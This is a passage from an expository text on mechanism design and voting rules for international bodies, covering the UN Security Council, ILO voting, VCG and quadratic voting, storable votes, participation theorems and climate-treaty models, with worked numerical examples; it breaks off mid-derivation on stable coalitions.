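Security Council resolutions can bind all 193 UN members, although only 15 vote on them, so the earlier problem of outvoted countries refusing to comply is even greater here. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) extends Maggi and Morelli's model to unequal countries. As in the original, a proposal works only if every country carries it out, and refusal ends the organisation. Countries cannot pay one another, but they can agree to carry out only part of a proposal, which reduces everyone's gains and losses in proportion.

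Caro-Burnett models the UN by assuming that the rules serve only the founders, the victors of 1945, who need the other countries to comply. In one example, a founder and two other countries each favour a proposal with probability 0.6. The founder gains 1 from a proposal it favours and loses 2 from one it opposes, while each of the others gains 1.5 or loses 1.

The founder would like to carry out every proposal it favours and no others. Each of the other countries would expect to gain 0.6 × (0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1) = 0.3 per round under that rule, even though it has no say. A country will accept a loss of 1 today for those future gains if its discount factor is at least about 0.77. If the discount factor is only 0.75, the founder has to compromise. Its best rule is to carry out a proposal it favours in full if at least one of the others also favours it, and to carry out about 65% of the proposal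 if both object. The founder keeps its veto, but the others gain some influence when both object, which is when they are most tempted to leave.

Caro-Burnett shows that, under certain conditions, a council can produce the same results by giving the founders permanent seats with vetoes and rotating the other seats. Five permanent seats, ten rotating seats and a threshold of nine votes satisfy the conditions, but so do many other combinations, so the model does not explain why the UN chose these numbers. The model also assumes that rotating members are chosen for each decision according to who favours it, whereas real members serve for two years and vote on whatever comes up. Caro-Burnett suggests that governments might reveal their preferences informally before the rotating members are elected, but they can hardly do so for a war that has not started.

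The evidence better supports a looser version of the idea, in which a country that has had to accept unwelcome decisions gains influence later. Caro-Burnett cites research by Dreher and colleagues, who found that countries are more likely to win a seat the longer they have been off the Council.

The Aix-Marseille School of Economics describes a similar theory, in which states that would otherwise refuse to cooperate get a veto, states that might break the agreement get extra weight, and states that will comply anyway get neither. This may be necessary for any agreement at all, but it gives every state a reason to look unreliable during the negotiations.

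### Votes for employers, workers and firms

In the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, employers and workers vote alongside governments. Each member state sends four delegates to the ILO's conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote individually, so a workers' delegate can vote against their own government. If a country sends only one of the two non-government delegates, that delegate may speak but not vote.

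A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If every delegate votes, governments have half of the votes, so they cannot adopt a convention alone. Governments and workers together can outvote the employers, who need more than 8% of the total votes from governments or workers to block a convention. Each country then decides whether to ratify.

Under Barberà and Jackson's theory, firms have some claim to a vote on rules that bind them, because the rules may cost them a lot, but the interests of the people whom the rules protect count too. Suppose a pollution rule would cost each of five firms 4 and benefit each of three countries by 10. The rule is worth adopting, since its benefits total 30 and its costs 20, but with one vote each the firms would defeat it by five to three. An industry could also gain votes by splitting into more companies. The ILO avoids both problems by giving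 employers a fixed quarter of the votes, however many firms there are.

Firms have a weaker claim to a veto than states do. A state can refuse to join a treaty, but a government can fine a firm or shut it down. This argument fails if the firm can easily move abroad or the government depends on it. Requiring a separate majority of firms, as the Montreal Protocol does for groups of countries, would let the industry block any rule meant to restrain it.

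Weighting votes by what each party stands to gain or lose would get the pollution rule adopted, but the firms could exaggerate their costs, just as the sellers could overstate the value of quotas.

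## Drawing out how much each party cares: payments, vote prices and vote budgets

Equal votes ignore how much each party cares, so five firms that would each lose 4 from a pollution rule could outvote three countries that would each gain 10. Weighting votes by declared stakes would encourage the parties to exaggerate. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, argue that older remedies such as supermajorities and weighted votes tend to produce gridlock or corruption. Mechanism designers instead require parties to give up money or influence over other decisions when they claim to care a lot.

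### Paying for the effect on others

Suppose countries A, B and C are considering a shared monitoring system that costs 90, and they would split the cost equally. Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, each country reports how much the system is worth to it, and they build it if the reported values add up to more than the cost. A country whose report changes the decision also pays a charge equal to the total amount the others lose from that change.

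| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 50 | 38 | 8 | 96 |
| Net benefit after paying 30 | 20 | 8 | −22 | 6 |
| Net benefit of the other two countries | −14 | −2 | 28 | |
| Charge | 14 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Final payoff | 6 | 6 | −22 | −10 |

The countries build the system because its value exceeds its cost by 6. Without A, they would not have built it, and B and C together would have been better off by 14, so A pays 14. B pays 2 for the same reason. C pays nothing because A and B would have built the system without C.

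A's report affects whether the countries build the system but not the size of A's charge. If A's true net benefit were only 10, it could get the system by exaggerating, but it would end up with 10 − 14 = −4. C could block the system by reporting a value of 0, but it would then pay the 28 that A and B lose, to save only 22. Truth-telling is best whatever the others report, so the mechanism is strategy-proof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that parties may rank the outcomes in any order, and here every country prefers to pay less.

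The 16 in charges must be paid to someone outside the group. If C received the money, it could gain by reporting a value of 3 instead of 8, because the countries would still build the system but the charges would rise to 19 and 7, giving C 26. Paying the money to an outsider removes this incentive but leaves the three countries 10 worse off in total than if they had never considered the system. C would rather not take part, and A and B would then not build the system, because it is worth only 88 to them.

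The mechanism is also open to collusion. If A and B agree to report a value of 60 each, neither changes the decision alone, so neither pays a charge. They could then get the system even if it were worth much less to them than it costs.

### Why some money is always left over

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no mechanism for such decisions can always be efficient, strategy-proof and budget balanced if the parties' values may lie anywhere in a wide range.

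The two-country case shows why. In any efficient and strategy-proof mechanism, each country's payoff must equal the group's net benefit minus a fee that depends only on what the others report. In the example, A and B each get the full 6, and C gets 6 − 28 = −22. With two countries, the payoffs add up to twice the net benefit minus the two fees. If no money leaves the group, the payoffs must also add up to the net benefit, so the fees must add up to the net benefit too.

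Suppose countries A and B may each gain 1 or lose 1 from a project. A pays a fee of F(+) if B reports a gain and F(−) if B reports a loss. B pays G(+) if A reports a gain and G(−) if A reports a loss.

- Both gain: F(+) + G(+) = 2
- Both lose, so they drop the project: F(−) + G(−) = 0
- Only B gains: F(+) + G(−) = 0
- Only A gains: F(−) + G(+) = 0

The first two lines say that the four fees add up to 2, while the last two say that they add up to 0.

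Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, shows that the total leftover surplus becomes very unlikely to be above zero when there are many participants, because a single participant then rarely changes the decision. This holds for thousands of similar citizens, but it is less reassuring for a few blocs of very different sizes.

### Balancing the budget with shared beliefs

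In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the budget by giving up strategy-proofness. Under their mechanism, truth-telling is best for a country that expects the others to be truthful. Each country pays for the expected effect of its report on the others instead of the actual effect.

Suppose country A would gain either 10 or 4 from a project and country B would lose either 9 or 2, and both know that each country's two figures are equally likely. The project is worthwhile unless A gains 4 and B loses 9. If neither country had to pay based on its claim, A would always claim 10 and B would always claim 9, so the project would always go ahead.

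When A claims 10 instead of 4, the project also goes ahead in the half of cases where B loses 9, so A pays B the average extra loss of 4.5. When B claims 2 instead of 9, the project also goes ahead in the half of cases where A gains only 4, so A pays B the average extra gain of 2. Leaving out this second payment, which A cannot influence, A gets 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 by telling the truth if it really gains 10, and 5 on average by claiming 4. If A gains only 4, it gets −0.5 by claiming 10 and 2 on average by telling the truth. B also does best to be truthful, and all the money stays between the two countries.

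The payments work only if the beliefs behind them are right. If A gains 10 and thinks there is only a 30% chance that B loses 9, A does better to claim a gain of 4, which gives it 7 on average instead of the 5.5 it would get by claiming 10. Hellwig considers it "highly implausible" that a designer would know what the parties believe about one another.

A party may also refuse to take part. After all payments, an A that gains 4 is better off by 1 on average, while a B that loses 9 is worse off by 2.25. A flat payment of 2.25 from A would cover B's loss, but A would then be worse off and leave. Hellwig shows that this conflict is general. The parties can all expect to gain if they sign before learning their own values, but some will want to refuse once they know them.

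### A price on votes

Under *quadratic voting*, a party can buy v votes for v², so two votes cost 4 and ten votes cost 100. A party that already has v votes pays about 2v for each further one. If one more vote raises its chance of winning by p, that vote is worth p × u to a party with u at stake. The party therefore buys votes until the two are equal, at

v = p × u / 2

If p is the same for everyone, each party's votes are proportional to its stake. In the pollution example with p = 0.1, each country buys 0.5 votes and each firm 0.2, so the rule passes by 1.5 to 1.

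No other pricing rule has this effect. If every vote cost the same, parties with small stakes would buy none and those with large stakes would buy as many as they could afford. If v votes cost v³, votes would be proportional to the square root of the stake, and the firms would narrowly win, because 5 × √4 = 10 while 3 × √10 is about 9.5.

The money can go back to the parties if each receives an equal share of what the others paid. Quadratic voting can balance its budget because it is not strategy-proof, since the best number of votes to buy depends on p, and therefore on what the others do. It is also only approximately efficient. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) proves that the inefficiency disappears as the number of voters becomes large. It also finds that p is not the same for all voters, so the simple argument above is only a guide. The theorem gives little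 assurance for three blocs, or even 27 states.

Another objection is that wealth skews the votes. If a dollar matters half as much to a rich government as to a poor one, the rich government buys twice as many votes for the same underlying stake. Most users avoid this by giving each voter an equal budget of credits that cannot be spent on anything else, the version that Gitcoin's *Quadratic Voting* (2026) describes. But the votes then show only which issues matter most to each voter, because a voter who cares little about anything on the ballot has as many credits as one whose livelihood depends on the outcome.

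Splitting a purchase among several buyers makes votes much cheaper. A bloc that buys 27 votes as a single party pays 729, while 27 allies who buy one vote each pay 27 in total. This favors a government with many loyal allies or a firm with many subsidiaries. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) cites work by Weyl that found the method fairly robust to some forms of collusion. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) cites an analysis that found it less resistant to collusion than voting in which votes are proportional to the amount spent.

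*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) compared ways of rewarding projects that have already proved useful. In 10,000 simulations, attempts at manipulation changed the results less under quadratic voting than under rules based on the average or median vote. The manipulative voters acted individually, so the simulations provide little evidence about blocs.

### What users of quadratic voting have found

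In 2019 the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to decide which spending bills mattered most to them. According to Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019), each member had 100 tokens, enough for ten votes on one bill or five votes on each of four. In 2021 Democrats in both chambers used it to rank more than 80 bills competing for $50 million, and Senate Republicans held their own poll in 2022.

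RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* reports that the legislators' polls gave party leaders a clear set of priorities. RadicalxChange is a foundation that promotes quadratic voting and supplied the software. The polls were anonymous and non-binding, and the governor's office did not adopt the results of some similar polls among state agencies. The legislators' polls show that busy politicians can use quadratic voting, but nobody tested whether another method would have produced a worse list.

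Two studies did make comparisons. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias surveyed residents of Brisbane, Australia, randomly assigning suburbs to either quadratic voting or an ordinary scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". City councillors then received the results of one survey or the other. Their votes followed residents' views about equally closely in both groups, but with only about 25 councillors the study could have missed a modest difference.

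Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, found that quadratic voting was better than an ordinary scale at identifying Americans who cared enough about an issue to act on it. Adding a question about how important the issue was to the respondent also improved on the ordinary scale, so the simpler question may be enough for a survey. Negotiators have a stronger reason to exaggerate, because their answers determine what they get, and the study did not test either method under that incentive.

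### Saving votes for what matters

States that face many decisions together can give up influence on some to gain it on others, instead of paying money. Casella (2005) proposed such a scheme in *Storable votes*, with the European Union in mind. Each committee member gets one vote per meeting and may save it for later.

Suppose two members meet twice. With ordinary votes, a coin toss settles every disagreement. With storable votes, a member who saves the first vote has two at the second meeting and beats a rival who has only one. Saving a vote lowers the chance of winning today by as much as it raises the chance of winning next time. So a member who weighs both meetings equally should vote today only if today's issue matters more to it than an average issue, whatever the other member does.

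Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, tested a version of the scheme on 182 students in groups of two, three or six. Each student had one regular vote per proposal, plus two bonus votes for a series of two proposals or three for a series of three. A computer randomly set how much each proposal was worth to each student. In the table, 0% means a coin toss settles every disagreement and 100% means the side with more at stake always wins.

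| Group size | Ordinary votes, predicted | Storable votes, two proposals, predicted | Storable votes, three proposals, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 37% | 53% |
| 3 | 86% | 80–86% | 81% |
| 6 | 81% | 87% | 86% |

The students' actual earnings matched the predictions almost exactly because nearly all of them cast more votes when they had more at stake, even though few followed the best strategy precisely. Groups of three did no better with storable votes than with ordinary votes, and often did worse, because a member who had saved enough votes could outvote the other two on the last proposal despite hardly caring about it. Casella's analysis suggests that storable votes do better when there are more voters, more meetings or less polarised preferences.

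Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tried both storable and quadratic votes with 647 Californians, asking them about four propositions prepared for the 2016 state ballot. Some received one bonus vote to use on any of the four. Others used a simplified form of quadratic voting and chose between four weak votes on separate propositions and fewer, stronger ones.

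Both methods gave the same four results as majority voting. To see how often they might differ, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each sample. A minority won at least one proposition in about a third of them. With the votes people actually cast, storable votes recovered 29% of the benefit majority voting missed and quadratic votes recovered 64%, although the differences in average benefit were not statistically significant. When a minority won something, voters were worse off overall than under majority voting in 28% of simulations with storable votes and 36% with quadratic votes. One reason may be that people concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single strongest vote, although theory recommended it for only 24%.

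### Linking many decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005) shows that a stricter budget can come close to the ideal result if there are enough decisions. In its example, two parties face a yes-or-no decision. Each has either 1 or 2 at stake, for or against, and all four possibilities are equally likely. With only one decision, both will always claim to have 2 at stake, so they can do no better than vote and toss a coin to break ties.

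Now suppose they face two decisions and disagree on both. A has 2 at stake in the first and 1 in the second, while B has 1 at stake in the first and 2 in the second. Two coin tosses would give each party 1.5 on average. If each may claim a high stake only once, A wins the first decision, B wins the second, and both get 2. If A claimed its high stake on the second decision instead, both decisions would be ties and A would get 1.5 on average.

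With K decisions, each party must claim each level of interest as often as it should occur on average, which here is K/4 times. Sometimes a party has to misreport because its real stakes don't fit the quota. The share of decisions affected shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, so halving it takes at most about four times as many decisions. The result requires no money and no comparison of one party's satisfaction with another's, and the gains from collusion also vanish as K grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a detail in the 2007 paper's definition of truthfulness but confirmed the theorem.

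The theorem assumes that each party's stakes vary independently from one decision to the next and that everyone knows how often each level occurs. An oil exporter that strongly opposes every climate proposal breaks the first assumption, and a quota would force it to claim support for half of them. Under equal quotas, an island state that may disappear under the sea could also claim strong stakes no more often than a country with little to lose. The method suits bodies that decide many varied questions, such as the EU's Council, better than a climate conference that returns to the same dispute each year.

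If the decisions are made one after another, the parties must also be patient, since using up part of a quota today matters only to a party that cares about later decisions. Each party must also accept the whole package or none of it. The theorem still holds if parties can withdraw from the package after seeing all the results, as Jackson and Sonnenschein allow. It fails if they can withdraw from single decisions, because a party can then misreport selectively and drop the results it dislikes. States usually have that option, since they ratify treaties one at a time.

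## Why parties refuse to join even a good agreement: the voluntary participation theorems

A government deciding whether to join a treaty can compare what it expects from joining with what it would get by refusing, its *disagreement payoff*. A mechanism satisfies *voluntary participation* if every party, knowing its own type, expects to do at least as well inside the mechanism as outside it. Economists have proved in several settings that no mechanism can both satisfy this requirement and be efficient. The theorems differ in what they assume the parties know and in what happens when one refuses, so a remedy that works under one theorem's assumptions may not work under another's.

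### Two parties

In the previous section's example, a project would bring country A a gain of 10 or 4 and country B a loss of 9 or 2, with the two figures in each pair equally likely. A B that stood to lose 9 did better by refusing the payments that kept both countries truthful. Other payments would not have helped. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the general result in 1983 for a seller and a buyer:

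1. Only the seller knows what giving up the good would cost it, and only the buyer knows what the good is worth to it.
2. Neither figure gives any clue to the other, and their possible ranges overlap, so trade may or may not be worthwhile.
3. Each party can refuse after learning its own figure.
4. Nobody else puts in money.
5. Therefore no mechanism makes them trade exactly when the good is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

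In the example, A is the buyer and B sells its consent. If an A that gains 10 claims to gain only 4, the project goes ahead half the time, and each time it is worth 6 more to this A than to one that really gains 4. An A that gains 10 will therefore tell the truth only if it ends up with at least 3 more than an A that gains 4. Likewise, a B that loses 2 must end up with at least 3.5 more than a B that loses 9. The A that gains 4 and the B that loses 9 will accept nothing less than zero. Even if they get exactly zero, A needs 1.5 on average and B needs 1.75, for a total of 3.25. The project's net benefit is 8, 2 or 1 when it goes ahead and 0 when the countries rightly drop it, so the average is only 2.75, which is less than they need.

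Under the best possible agreement, the two countries drop the project in one-third of the cases where A gains 10 and B loses 9, forgoing 3% of the total benefit. If the seller's and the buyer's valuations are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the unavoidable loss is 16%.

Ronald Coase argued that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome no matter who holds the legal rights, a claim known as the *Coase theorem*. Grüner (2023), in *Freedom*, points out that this holds when everyone knows everyone else's preferences. When preferences are private, the right to refuse an agreement can conflict with efficiency, and a designer can guarantee an efficient outcome only if nobody has that right.

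### Many parties

Adding parties makes the problem much worse. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved the following:

1. A project goes ahead only if every party agrees.
2. Each party alone knows how much it would gain or lose, and its figure gives no clue to anyone else's.
3. Some parties would lose, or would gain less than their share of the cost, so the others have to make up the difference.
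4. Therefore the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls towards zero as the number of parties grows.

They also give an example in which this happens although everyone knows that the project is worthwhile.

Suppose a satellite network is worth either 10 or 0 to each country, with equal chances, and costs 3 per country. A country that values it at 0 will pay nothing. A country that values it at 10 could claim 0 and also pay nothing, so it will pay only to the extent that an honest claim makes the network more likely. With two countries, and a network built whenever at least one values it at 10, an honest claim raises the chance from 50% to 100%, so such a country will pay up to 5. The two countries together can then pay 5 on average, which covers the average cost of 4.5.

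With ten countries, the network is worth more than its cost if at least four of them value it. A keen country's honest claim now raises the chance that the network is built by only 16 percentage points, so that country will pay at most 1.64. The ten countries can collect 8.2 on average towards an average cost of 24.8. They can reduce the shortfall by building only when more countries want the network, but then they go without it in many cases where it is worth building.

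| Countries | Chance that the network is worth more than its cost | Highest chance that it is worth more than its cost and goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 81% | 58% |
| 10 | 83% | 41% |
| 20 | 94% | 22% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, see this pattern in the American oil industry. Several owners often hold land above the same oil field, and they agreed that running each field as a single operation would be more efficient. Yet in 1975, more than a century after oil was discovered in the United States, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were not fully under joint operation. The theorem would explain this, but so would ordinary haggling, in which owners hold out for a larger share even though everyone knows what each would gain.

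### When outsiders benefit anyway

In both theorems, a refusal can stop the project. A country that refuses to join a climate treaty usually cannot stop it, and it enjoys the results if the others go ahead. Saijo and Yamato (2010), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, prove that this can be enough to undermine an agreement even when the parties know one another's preferences perfectly. Their most general argument has these steps:

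1. Nobody can keep an outsider from enjoying the good.
2. If one party stays out, the others still provide some of the good for themselves.
3. When that party joins, the others do not contribute more than they did without it, so each dollar it pays adds at most a dollar's worth of the good.
4. At least one party values an extra dollar's worth of the good, on top of what the others provide without it, at no more than a dollar.
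5. Therefore that party does better by staying out.

In one of their examples, two parties have 3 and 4 units of money, and each unit buys one unit of the good. Each party's payoff is the money it keeps plus 2 × ln(y) for the first party or 3 × ln(y) for the second, where y is the amount of the good and ln is the natural logarithm. An efficient mechanism that charges each party according to how much it values the good collects 2 from the first and 3 from the second, so y is 5.

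| | Both join | It stays out alone |
|---|---|---|
| First party's payoff | 4.22 | 5.20 |
| Second party's payoff | 5.83 | 6.08 |

With payoffs of this form, a party joins such a mechanism only if it values the good at least 1.72 times as much as all the others combined, and at most one party can value it that much.

The result is similar if each party wants to keep a fixed share of its wealth and spend the rest on the good. The party that contributes least then stays out if it wants to keep more than 50% of its wealth with two parties, 20% with three and 3% with ten. Countries want to keep far more than 3% of their wealth for other purposes.

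Premise 4 does not hold for all preferences, so the theorem rules out a mechanism that always attracts everyone, but a particular agreement may still do so. Premise 3 can also fail. In the ten-country climate model, nine members each raise their abatement from 9 units to 10 when the tenth country joins, although the tenth still does better by staying out. Experiments have been a little more encouraging, and Saijo and Yamato note that cooperation emerged in some of them through spiteful behaviour, which their theory leaves out.

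### Bargaining that parties can skip

Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson used a similar idea against the Coase theorem in 2000. Saijo and Yamato describe their model, in which each party first decides whether to come to the table, and those who come then bargain over a good that they provide either in full or not at all. The argument is roughly this:

1. The parties at the table reach the best outcome for themselves as a group.
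2. Nobody can make a party come, and those who stay away enjoy the good too.
3. Coming to the table costs something, if only a little.
4. Therefore the parties may fail to provide a good that is worth far more than it costs, even though the bargaining itself works perfectly.

Suppose a telescope for tracking asteroids is worth 10 to each of ten countries and costs 45. Five countries are enough to pay for it. If exactly five join, each pays 9 and gains 1. None of the five would stay out, because the remaining four would gain only 40 in total and would not build it. The other five gain 10 each without paying, so they have no reason to join. The result is efficient, as Coase would expect.

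Suppose that attending the talks costs each country 1.5. Each of the five would lose 0.5 by coming, so nobody comes, and the ten countries together forgo a net benefit of at least 47.5. If the telescope cost 49 instead of 45, an attendance cost of 0.3 per country would be enough to stop it from being built.

The countries also have to settle which five will pay. If attendance is free and each country decides independently whether to attend, with the same probability, that probability is about 11% in equilibrium. Five or more countries then attend only about 0.3% of the time.

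### A climate agreement with private costs

Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2012), in *Solving the Global Warming Problem*, combine private information and sovereignty in a model with a very large number of small countries. A country's payoff is

α × e + (1 − α) × E − e² / (2θ) + t

where e is its own effort to cut pollution, E is the average effort of all countries and t is the money it receives, which is negative if it pays. The country keeps a share α of the benefit of its effort, for example through cleaner local air, and the rest goes to the whole world. A higher θ means that effort costs less, in money or in political trouble at home. Other countries can observe a country's effort but not its θ.

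A country acting alone chooses an effort of αθ, while the efficient effort is θ. A permit market can close this gap. Suppose every country has the same duty, equal to the average θ. Countries that do more than their duty sell the excess to those that do less, and the price settles at 1 − α. A unit of effort then brings a country α in local benefits and 1 − α in money, so each country chooses the efficient effort.

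The market still has to attract every country. The model assumes that a single refusal ends the whole agreement and sends everyone back to acting alone. Even with this harsh penalty, the least efficient countries refuse if

α > θmin / (2 × mean θ − θmin)

where θmin is the lowest θ of any country. Suppose α is 0.5 and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3. The mean is 2 and the threshold is 1/3, so the market fails.

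The least efficient country has a duty of 2 units. It does 1 unit itself and buys a permit for the other. It gets 0.5 from its own effort and 1 from the world's, and its effort and the permit cost 0.5 each, which leaves 0.5. If the agreement collapses, it does half a unit and ends up with 0.625, so it would refuse to join. So would every other country with a θ below about 1.33, which together make up a sixth of the total. If countries kept only 20% of the benefit of their effort, acting alone would be worth only 0.34 to the least efficient country, and it would join.

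Lighter duties for inefficient countries would solve the problem if anyone could identify those countries. But no one except the country itself knows a country's θ, so every country would claim to be inefficient.

Martimort and Sand-Zantman propose a menu of two options instead. Under the flat option, a country pays a fixed amount into a fund and carries on as before. Under the incentive option, it makes a larger payment and receives a subsidy for each unit of effort. In the example, the best menu under their formulas offers a flat payment of 0.37, or a payment of 0.69 with a subsidy of 0.39 per unit. Countries with θ below 1.17 choose the flat option.

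| | Payoff if θ = 1 | Payoff if θ = 2 | Payoff if θ = 3 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.750 |
| Permit market, if everyone joined | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 1.000 |
| Best menu | 0.625 | 0.975 | 1.371 | 0.977 |

The countries on the flat option pay exactly what the others' extra effort is worth to them, so they are no worse off than without an agreement. The menu achieves about 91% of the possible gain.

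The ideal subsidy would be 0.5, which is what a unit of effort is worth to the rest of the world. Financing it would require an upfront payment of 0.98 from the countries that receive it. A quarter of all countries would then choose the flat option and make only half of the efficient effort. Cutting the subsidy to 0.39 leaves countries on the incentive option 11% below the efficient effort, but the loss is small because the units they skip are worth barely more than they cost. The gain is larger because countries with a θ between 1.17 and 1.5 switch to the incentive option, which raises their effort from 50% to 89% of the efficient level.

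The menu depends on the threat that one refusal will end the whole agreement. If the others would carry on, a country on the flat option could leave, keep its 0.37 and still enjoy almost exactly the same climate. The threat is also hard to believe, for the same reason as the threat to end all cooperation in Maggi and Morelli's model. Martimort and Sand-Zantman acknowledge in a later version, *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate-Change Agreements* (2016), that limits on enforcement and commitment could hinder the menu and make business as usual more likely.

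### When one country's preferences hint at another's

Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem assumes that each party's value gives no clue to the others' values. This is often unrealistic, since governments read the same science, and one that values a stable climate highly will probably expect others to as well. A mechanism can use such links by making the parties bet on one another's reports.

*The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman 2004) gives an example that can be scaled up to the satellite network. Two countries each value the network at 10 or 0, and it now costs 9 in total. If their values are independent, they cannot always build it when they should. Suppose instead that each country thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other's value matches its own. Payments similar to those in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism then make both truthful, but a country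 that values the network at 0 expects to lose 1.67, while one that values it at 10 expects to gain 5.67.

The designer then adds a bet. Each country receives 9 if the other claims a value of 0 and pays 13 if the other claims 10. A country that values the network at 0 expects to win 1.67, which cancels its loss. A country that values it at 10 expects to lose 5.67, which cancels its gain, so a country with either value is willing to join. Neither country has a reason to lie because of the bet, since its result depends only on what the other one reports. The scheme collects more than the network costs, and the designer can return the surplus in equal shares.

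Neeman objects that this works only because a country's beliefs reveal its value. Suppose some countries value the network at 0, perhaps because their governments depend on an industry that opposes it, but still expect the others to be keen. They would expect to lose the bet, so they would refuse to join. If the designer changes the bet to bring them in, a keen country can pretend to be one of them. With such countries in the group, the chance of providing the good again falls to zero as the group grows, however strongly the parties' information is correlated.

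*Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) reaches the opposite conclusion for large groups, without requiring anyone to pay after losing a bet. In the simplest version, a plant would harm some residents and not others, and any one of them can veto it. A hidden common factor, such as the true toxicity of the fumes, determines how many are likely to be harmed. The firm pays compensation only if every resident reports harm. Residents who would not be harmed consider unanimous reports less likely than those who would be, and the gap widens as the group grows. Lying therefore becomes less attractive, and in a large enough group the plant can operate whenever it should.

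The payments in this scheme would be hard for governments to accept. With 195 parties and a common factor that is equally likely to put the share of sufferers anywhere between 0 and 100%, a party that suffers thinks there is about a 1% chance that all the others do too. When the party is paid, the payment has to be 98 times its expected harm, but 99% of the time it gets nothing. Pesendorfer's model also excludes the countries in Neeman's objection, because parties with the same beliefs always have the same costs in the model.

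Lehrer and Neeman study parties that know a lot about their neighbours but learn little from their own situation about the group as a whole. If the mechanism treats all parties alike, voluntary bargaining then fails in large groups, just as it does with independent information. They give a counterexample in which everyone has the same preferences and a simple fine for conflicting reports makes everyone report truthfully. The result's relevance to climate talks therefore depends on how much a government can learn about costs elsewhere from its own private costs. These are mainly political, and a government probably learns little about politics in other countries from the political cost of closing its own coal region.

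### Goods that members can withhold or must provide whole

The satellite network is much more likely to be funded if countries can be excluded from it. Suppose 100 countries can keep its data from those that don't pay, and they set a fee of 7. A country that values the network at 10 gains 3 by paying, and it can no longer get the data by claiming a value of 0. The network costs 300, so 43 payers are enough. If each country is equally likely to value the network at 10 or 0, at least 43 will pay about 93% of the time, compared with 0.3% when nobody could be excluded. But exclusion can be wasteful. If the other countries valued the data at 2 instead of 0, the fee would keep them out even though letting them use it would cost nothing. Nobody can withhold a stable climate from countries that don't pay, but members of an agreement can impose trade penalties on them, as a later section discusses.

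Countries also have more reason to join when a good comes all at once. Each of the five countries paying for the telescope knows that its own refusal would mean no telescope. Saijo and Yamato's main theorems concern goods that countries can provide in any amount, where one country's absence only slightly reduces the total. Cutting emissions is mostly like this, unless the world is close to a known tipping point.

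A designer can make every party decisive by providing the good only if everyone joins. Saijo and Yamato point out that this requires enough power to stop the others from producing it on their own. This rule also solves only part of the problem, since Mailath and Postlewaite already assume that any party can stop the project by refusing. Their result holds because one party's report about its own value hardly affects the decision in a large group.

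### When refusing leads to a vote

The theorems about private information usually assume that if any party refuses, there is no project. Grüner and Koriyama (2012), in *Public goods, participation constraints, and democracy*, assume instead that a refusal leads to a majority vote, with the cost split equally. They show that there may then be an efficient mechanism that everyone accepts.

Suppose three countries each value a project at either 50 or 0, with equal chances, and the project costs 24. It is worth building if at least one country values it at 50. An efficient mechanism that covers the cost and gives countries no reason to understate their value has to charge a country that values the project at 0 at least 0.75 on average. If a refusal stops the project, that country refuses. If a refusal leads to a vote, the country has to pay 8 if both of the others vote yes, which has a one in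 four chance. It expects to lose 2 under the vote, so it accepts the mechanism's charge of 0.75. A country that values the project at 50 also accepts, because it expects to gain 36.75 under the mechanism and 31.5 under the vote.

The result does not hold for all distributions of values. Suppose 101 countries consider the satellite network under the original rules, with no exclusion. A country that values it at 0 would expect to lose about 1.4 from a vote, because the vote would pass about half the time and each country would then pay 3. An efficient mechanism would build the network almost every time and would have to charge that country nearly 3, so the country would prefer the vote.

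Between states, a fallback of this kind also needs a body whose majority can make the losers pay. The European Union comes close to this where it decides by majority, but the climate convention has nothing like it. States could create such a body only by giving up the right to refuse, which they have good reasons to keep. Grüner argues that this right can be worth keeping even though it reduces efficiency, because whoever designs the rules may be self-interested and impose very unequal outcomes. He cites work by Felix Bierbrauer in which people give up the right only if the designer is benevolent enough.

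In Grüner's definition, the right to refuse also protects a party from collective punishment by those who join. He notes that mechanisms without this protection can generally achieve more outcomes, because members can then punish parties that stay out.

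## How large a self-enforcing treaty can be

Some countries may sign a treaty even if others will not. A *stable coalition* is a group of signatories that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Its size shows how much cooperation countries can sustain when each is free to stay out.

In the climate model with b = c = 1, suppose K countries sign. They choose the abatement that is best for the K of them together, which is K units each, while every outsider abates 1 unit. A member that leaves cuts its own abatement from K units to 1 and saves (K² − 1)/2 in costs. But total abatement falls by 2 × (K − 1) units, half of it because the leaver does less and half because each of the K − 1 remaining members does one unit less, having one country fewer to consider. A member therefore stays if

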